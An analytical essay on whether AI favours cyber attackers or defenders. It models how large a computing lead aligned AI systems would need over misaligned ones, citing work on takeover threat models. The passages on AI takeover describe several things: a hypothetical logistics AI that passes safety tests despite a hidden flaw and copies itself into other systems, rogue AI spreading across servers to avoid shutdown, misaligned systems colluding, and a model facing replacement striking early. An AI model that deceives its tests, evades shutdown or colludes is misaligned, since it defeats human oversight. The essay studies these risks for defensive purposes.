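Most organisations don't write the software they depend on, so they benefit from these tools only when they install the resulting fixes. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that hopeful predictions about AI and security apply mainly to a few "leading-edge" companies. They cite Google, which used AI to find a flaw in a widely used database program and fixed it before release.

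"Trailing-edge" organisations, by contrast, run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

Murphy and Stone think many of these organisations have been safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better uses for their time. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in labour and succeeds one time in ten. It pays only if a success is worth more than $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the threshold falls to $10,000, and many small firms become worth attacking. Leaving low-value targets undefended was safe against an attacker who could strike only once, but it then becomes risky.

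AI also lets attackers exploit new flaws sooner, so even if a slow organisation became as fast as today's best defenders, it would be too slow. Its staff would still need to get approval, test each update and find a time to restart the machines.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that growing investment on both sides eventually favours the defender, but this holds only if defenders do invest. Murphy and Stone point out that many companies increase their security spending only after an attack succeeds.

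However, cheaper attacks may not increase damage proportionally. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* notes that an attack has many steps, and making one cheaper can move the bottleneck to another. More attacks also mean more chances of detection and arrest. A security company that spots a new attack on one customer can protect its other customers too, including those with hardly any security staff.

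But security companies also have to be careful, because a hasty update can block legitimate users or crash machines, as CrowdStrike's did. Attackers can try new tools straight away and discard the ones that fail. The institute therefore expects rapid change to favour attackers until the pace slows.

### A day to attack, three months to fix

Attackers can start exploiting a flaw long before defenders patch it. In December 2026, attackers began exploiting flaws in OpenEMR, a health-record system that about 100,000 medical providers use, a day after a security company disclosed the first ones, according to Monitum OT's *Attackers exploit OpenEMR medical record flaws a day after disclosure* (2026). This is only one case, but attackers were even quicker with the PHP flaws in October. The credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws under attack typically take three months to patch, according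 to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

The table shows what such delays would mean for 1,000 organisations that all need the same fix, assuming the same share of the remaining organisations install it each day.

| Time for half to install the fix | Still open after 1 day | Still open after 14 days | Still open after 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 days | 992 | 898 | 794 |
| 14 days | 952 | 500 | 226 |
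| 3 days | 794 | 39 | 1 |
| 1 day | 500 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

If attacks begin after one day, nearly 80% of members are still open to attack, even in a group where half install the fix within three days. Faster installation helps a great deal if attackers need weeks to work through their targets, but much less if they can reach every open target on the first day. Real groups also tend to include machines that nobody ever updates, which the table leaves out.

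So far, AI has helped most with the steps that were easiest to speed up. The AI Cyber Challenge systems took 45 minutes to submit a fix, while maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found. Installing a fix then typically takes about three months. These figures come from different sets of flaws, but they suggest that writing every fix instantly would only shorten the total delay from about 15 weeks to 13.

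### Water plants and hospitals

Some of the most important weaknesses have little to do with undiscovered flaws in code. Waqas (2026), in *CISA*, reports that hackers attacked more than 100 US water systems in July 2026. They reached some of the utilities' controls through industrial controllers and mobile modems that were open to the internet. Searching source code for flaws doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to find each exposed device and disconnect or protect it. That work grows with the number of sites.

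A weak site can also endanger its neighbours. Paganini (2026) reports in *Booba Ransomware Attack on Water Plant Reveals Monitoring Blind Spot* that ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays) spread from a US water plant to local government systems. A defender who counted the plant and the government systems as separate targets would have underestimated the possible loss.

Containing an attack can also disrupt services. Paganini (2026) describes in *UNM Health Shuts Clinics and Diverts Patients During Security Incident* how UNM Health, a hospital system in New Mexico, diverted ambulances and cancelled appointments while it dealt with a security incident. Cerrudo (2026) reports in *PHP Vulnerability Fallout After European Government Websites Go Offline* that some European governments took their websites offline during the PHP emergency. A hospital's emergency department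 can't wait a day for a fix the way a website usually can.

In September 2026, the Google-owned security company Wiz invited all infrastructure operators to apply for free AI scans of their public websites and applications, and specifically mentioned under-resourced utilities, as Geller (2026) reports in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads*. But an operator has to know about the offer, apply, authorise the scan and fix what it finds, which the utilities with the fewest staff may be least able to do.

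### Which advantages grow with the number of targets?

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. Lohn doesn't try to add them up, and concludes that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer". The table sorts all eighteen by what happens to each advantage as the number of targets grows.

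| As targets are added | Attackers' advantages | Defenders' advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Usually grows | They need only one success; they choose whom to strike; targets are easy to find; defences have systematic weaknesses; defences have systemic weaknesses | None |
| Grows if defenders share or can replace one another | None | They shape the digital terrain; they can be resilient; they can observe their networks; they outnumber attackers |
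| Changes little | They choose when to strike; they choose their goals; defence must be reliable; defence has more bureaucracy | Attackers must get through every defence; defenders can add local resources; attacks take time; attacks risk escalation; attackers lack legitimacy |

The first attacking advantage grows only in a weakest-link defence. The advantage of choosing whom to strike grows more generally, because a larger group is more likely to contain a very weak member. If one organisation in a hundred takes more than a year to install a fix, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including one that slow. A group of a thousand almost certainly includes one, and an attacker who can scan easily will find it.

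A weakness is usually called systematic if it recurs in many places, like the flaws in PHP, and systemic if it lets trouble spread from one place to another, as it did from the water plant to the local government.

The third row covers advantages, such as layers of defence, that work in much the same way at each target. Attackers' risk of arrest or retaliation grows with the number of targets they attack, not the number that exist. Choosing when to strike can also become more valuable if many targets rely on the same repair crews.

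Defenders have to coordinate to get the advantages in the middle row. If a thousand hospitals each watch only their own network, each learns little from attacks on the others, while a company that watches all thousand can use the first attack to protect the other 999. Lohn notes that state, local, tribal and territorial governments manage much of the critical infrastructure in the United States, so no single owner can order every site to share information or install a fix. A small water utility can still get much of the benefit through a supplier that has permission to change the utility's systems as well as monitor them.

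## How large a lead would aligned AI systems need over misaligned ones?

If aligned AI systems spend 5% of their computing power on defence, and one unit of defence matches one unit of attack, they would need about 200 times the computing power of misaligned systems to match them at each of ten targets whose loss would be fatal. Other plausible assumptions give ratios from four to one to 200,000 to one, so the calculation is more useful for showing what the lead depends on than for predicting its size.

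Aligned systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend. The calculation treats every misaligned system as an attacker and every aligned one as a possible defender. In practice, an aligned system that carries out its owner's plan for a coup would be an attacker.

### A share of the world's computing power

Suppose misaligned systems hold a share s of the world's computing power and can aim all of it at any one target. Aligned systems hold the rest, but they spend only a fraction f of it on defence because their owners want most of it for other work. There are n independent targets, and losing any of them is fatal. Matching one unit of attack costs the defenders c units. If they have to commit before they know where the attack will come, and the larger force always wins, they can match the attackers at every target when

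$$f(1-s)\geq n\,c\,s.$$

The largest share that misaligned systems could hold is therefore

$$s=\frac{f}{f+nc}.$$

With f = 5%, n = 10 and c = 1, that is about 0.5%. The aligned systems then have nc/f = 200 times as much total computing power as the misaligned ones. The resource ratio R is only 10 because it compares only the computing power that each side commits to the fight. The other factor of 20 is there because the defenders use a twentieth of their computing power for defence, while the attackers use all of theirs to attack.

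A lead of 200 to one is twenty times as large as the United States' lead over China in computing power, which was about ten to one in late 2025, according to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

| Assumption changed | Total lead needed | Largest misaligned share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (f = 5%, n = 10, c = 1) | 200 to 1 | 0.5% |
| Half of aligned computing power goes to defence | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
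| Any one loss is survivable | 100 to 1 | 1.0% |
| Each mobile reserve can reach five targets in time | 40 to 1 | 2.4% |
| One shared defence covers all ten targets | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| Matching a unit of attack costs ten units | 2,000 to 1 | 0.05% |
| There are a hundred fatal targets | 2,000 to 1 | 0.05% |

Redundancy, mobility and shared fixes all reduce the number of targets that need their own full defence. Aligned systems can also devote more of their computing power to defence. If they devote half of it and each mobile reserve can cover five of the ten targets, a lead of four to one is enough.

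The formula applies to a defender who wants certainty in an auction contest. In a lottery contest, a 95% chance of holding ten essential targets requires R = 195, or a total lead of 3,900 to one. If losses add up instead, the same lead protects much more. With a hundred equally valuable targets, a lead of 200 to one keeps the average loss to 5%, while ruling out any loss would take 2,000 to one.

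### What computing power leaves out

Two systems that run on the same chips can differ greatly in ability, and a defender may be short of repair crews or legal permission rather than computing power. Attackers might also steal computing power, which would increase their share and reduce the defenders'.

The cost c is especially hard to estimate. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in the fixes they offer to overworked software maintainers. Attacking this way cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defences detected only about 62% of the attacks. If c were 1,000 at all ten targets, the required lead would be 200,000 to one. But this estimate is based on one method of attack, and c could fall sharply if AI systems learned to review fixes reliably.

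The cost can also change during a conflict. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker whose AI strengthens its attacks and also makes existing defences less effective. The second effect is zero until there are defences to weaken, so an early estimate of c may be too low.

A lead can also be measured in time. *The Polarity Problem* considers how long an attack takes to develop, how long the defence takes, and how far the defender lags behind the attacker. If the attack takes nine months and the defence takes four, a defender up to five months behind can still finish in time. If the defence takes ten months instead, the defender needs a lead of at least a month.

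Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has one that works about as well. Humans and aligned systems with 99% of the resources could then expect roughly 99% of the influence. The assumption is much less help to a defender whose opponent only needs to destroy something, because copying the attack doesn't protect the target. With 99% of computing power, f = 5% and c = 1, the defenders have a resource ratio of 4.95, which leaves a breach probability of at least 60% when there are ten essential targets.

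How large the misaligned share might become is also uncertain. In the central case of EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of the AI labour that goes into building new AI. The researchers chose 10% as a "high risk" line, somewhat arbitrarily. These are shares of labour, not of computing power, and uncooperative systems need not join a coordinated attack. But if attackers held 25% of computing power, the defenders would have only three times as much. Using half of their computing power for defence would give R = 1.5, enough for a full garrison at one target.

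### Which losses would be fatal?

The required lead is proportional to n, the number of targets whose loss would be fatal, so it matters which losses count as fatal. A loss is fatal if the defenders can't reverse it before it leads to their defeat.

Power grids are a borderline case. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a failed AI model at a bank, which might send an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which might cut off power or water. A country can recover from a day without electricity, but a failure lasting months could bring down hospitals, water supplies and communications too. The paper also points out that AI depends on power and water while the grid increasingly depends on AI. An attack on the grid could therefore shut down some of the systems that are supposed to defend everything else. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will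 be able to step in and run things by hand.

Disease is different because a pathogen spreads by itself after release. A single release could cause a catastrophe, so the defender may have to secure every laboratory that could produce the pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. However, people can stop an epidemic without preventing every infection if they keep the average case from infecting more than one other person.

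Protecting nuclear weapons comes closer to a weakest-link defence. Nine countries have them, and if misaligned AI systems could start a global nuclear war through any one country's command system, there would be at least nine fatal targets. No single defender could protect them all, since each government controls its own command system.

Courts, election offices and banks usually have ways to undo damage. A higher court can overturn a corrupt ruling, officials can recount paper ballots, and a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment. The total harm from attacks on these institutions is therefore mostly the sum of the separate losses. The losses become more dangerous if the attacker also controls the ways to undo them. An appeal is no protection if the same compromised AI system advises both courts, and a recount needs paper records that the attacker hasn't altered. A few election offices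 could also decide a close national election, and the winners might then weaken the courts that could have reversed the result.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, it will be through many small losses, a "death by 1,000 cuts", rather than a single event. Whether this happens depends on how quickly people can repair the damage. Suppose attackers compromise 5% of sound institutions each year and defenders restore half of the compromised ones. The compromised share settles at about 9%. If defenders restore only 5% a year, it rises towards 50%, and if they restore none, it passes 50% in 14 years and keeps rising.

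Sources also disagree about whether to focus on preventing extinction or loss of control. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND researchers found AI could cause human extinction, but only with extreme difficulty. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control would be in no hurry and could cause extinction slowly. The two goals correspond to different games. To cause extinction directly, an attacker has to reach every group of survivors, so humanity has something like a best-shot defence, in which one group's survival is enough. Taking lasting control may require only one success, at a target such as a military command system. The reply is persuasive, so n should count the routes to lasting control rather than the ways to kill everyone.

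### Defenders who have to follow rules

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AI systems could fail to stop dangerous ones because attack is easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and defenders may lack resources. These problems raise c and lower f in the formula. If c is 10 and f is 1%, defending ten targets requires a lead of 10,000 to one.

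Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building these systems or letting a friendly AI defend the world without accepting human correction. If the required lead is 10,000 to one, it makes sense to concentrate on keeping s close to zero. The case for this is weaker where one defence can protect many targets, because n is much smaller.

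Barten and Martin (2025), of the Existential Risk Observatory, add a legal constraint in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*. An aligned defender has to obey the law, while a misaligned attacker can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people. Unless the attacking system's owner consented, perhaps only an official "police AI" could stop the system, and only after the system broke the law. The defender would therefore have to move second, with fewer options, and a fast attack might be over before the defender was allowed to respond. Law-abiding systems do have some advantages, including public credibility, legal access to money and cooperation from the authorities.

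Barten and Martin recommend many imperfect layers of defence. In their invented example, a logistics AI passes its safety tests despite a hidden flaw and places copies of itself in other systems. Cybersecurity tools and wider monitoring detect the pattern, and people shut the AI down before it can do more. The defence works because the later layers can detect what the safety tests missed, and because the AI moves slowly enough for people to respond. A sudden attack by an AI that had just escaped from a laboratory would leave them much less time.

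Barten and Martin also state a "single domain theorem", which says that if attackers can win in one area that is sufficient for a takeover, they defeat the whole defence, however strong the other areas are. This is the weakest-link condition. When costs differ between targets, the sum of the costs replaces nc in the share formula. If nine targets each cost 1 per unit of attack to defend and the tenth costs 100, the sum is 109 and the required lead is 2,180 to one. More than nine-tenths of that lead is for the tenth target, so lowering the cost of defending it would help more than any improvement elsewhere. They conclude that the balance between attack and defence is still uncertain, and that a world with many AI systems could be in danger even if researchers had solved alignment.

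Obedience may put an aligned AI at a disadvantage. In a reply to Christiano, the researcher Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands the user's goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned systems exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that the AI he had in mind would follow broader wishes, such as gaining useful resources while keeping the user in control. That would reduce the disadvantage, but only if users let their systems act on those wishes.

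### Does the defender have to be the strongest?

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, includes an ending in which a misaligned AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this scenario while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could equip buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

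Buterin suggests that cleaner air might reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together these would reduce it by a factor of 18. A disease that normally spreads from each case to 15 other people would then spread to fewer than one on average, so outbreaks would die out. An attacker would gain little by releasing it in twelve cities instead of one, because the same defences would work in each. But cleaning the air requires equipment in most of the world's buildings, and the cost grows with the number of buildings.

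Buterin's argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities, rather than puppets of the leading AI, must control physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. It must also not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. In Blotto terms, Buterin assumes that the targets share no weakness. A hundred cities with separate defences might survive the loss of ten, but if they all use one supplier's security system, an attacker could defeat them all by compromising that supplier.

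Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a friendly rival could prepare for any particular attack, but expects power to be too concentrated by then. He thinks the rival probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but fears that aligning a system would delay a company by more than three months. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson replies that a six-month lead should be fine, because a takeover and the physical infrastructure for it would take years. They disagree about how long an attack takes, which can matter as much as the size of the lead.

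Abram Demski raises the problem that AI systems could share flaws, since even hundreds of companies might train them with similar methods and data. Suppose five defending systems each have a 10% chance of being secretly misaligned. The chance that all five are misaligned is one in 100,000 if the chances are independent, but one in ten if any misalignment comes from a flaw they all share. A misaligned defender also moves its computing power to the attackers' side. If a hundred equal systems make up the aligned side of a 200-to-one lead, losing one to the attackers raises their share from 0.5% to about 1.5%, three times the limit.

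Several misaligned systems might also combine their resources. Lukas Finnveden thinks they would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggests one of the systems might get a better deal by siding with humans, but Thane Ruthenis doubts humans could enforce such a deal against a superintelligent system.

Spreading powerful AI to more defenders is also risky. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* argues that doing so would favour bad actors if even one cheap technology could cause an existential catastrophe. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a similar danger, in which AI systems that obey their owners spread until one owner causes a disaster. If each of 1,000 owners independently had a 0.1% chance of ordering a catastrophic attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63%. Buterin's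 case is therefore strongest for defences such as air filters, which many people can use without also gaining a powerful weapon.

### Deterring and pursuing the attacker

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central system of surveillance. Kokotajlo answers that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since it isn't feasible to give everyone body armour. Pursuing attackers is attractive when there are many targets, because the resources it takes depend more on how many attackers there are than on how many places they might strike.

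Although a defender has to hold every target, an attacker has to stay hidden at every step. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery. The defender notices it 65% of the time. If the attacker needs to complete ten such attacks, the chance that none of them is noticed is less than one in 30,000. More targets therefore don't always favour an attacker that has to hit many of them, provided the defender can respond before the final step. An attacker that needs only one target still has a 35% chance of going unnoticed.

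Deterrence also requires an attacker with something to lose. Suppose a misaligned system values taking control at 100 and its present position at 20, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20%. This fits Buterin's argument that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. But Barten and Martin cite Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Such a model's present position is worth almost nothing, so a 1% chance of success may be enough.

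Defenders also have to know whom to punish. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker was a key need. A government that mistakenly blamed another country could start a war without affecting the AI.

Shutting down a rogue system may be harder than finding it. It could copy itself across many servers, so stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet, as Vox reports. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), RAND examined electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI deployed against the rogue system, and found none reliable.

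Speed matters because the misaligned share can grow. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles each month, it passes the 0.5% limit in a little over ten weeks. If defenders shut down half of the misaligned copies after each doubling, the share stays at 0.1%. If they shut down only 40%, it grows by a fifth each month and passes the limit in about nine months.

### Making fewer losses fatal

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience lowers n, the number of targets in the share formula. If better backups and repair plans made five of the ten fatal losses recoverable, the required lead would fall from 200 to one to 100 to one. Doubling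 the defenders' spending would have the same effect.

This assumes that the defenders can still act after the attack, which fits banks and local power failures better than a nuclear war. It also works only if the attack leaves the repair systems intact. Backup generators don't help for long if the fuel company needs the grid to run its pumps, and a plan to restore the grid with AI needs data centres that still have power.

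Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. This may slow some harms, but it also slows defensive preparations. Pendleton and colleagues want operators to build in resilience now, before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that changes become very expensive.

The formula also assumes that defenders can put their computing power where it is needed. If a water utility has no defences and nobody else is allowed to protect its systems, a small attack can succeed there even if aligned systems elsewhere have a million times the attacker's computing power.
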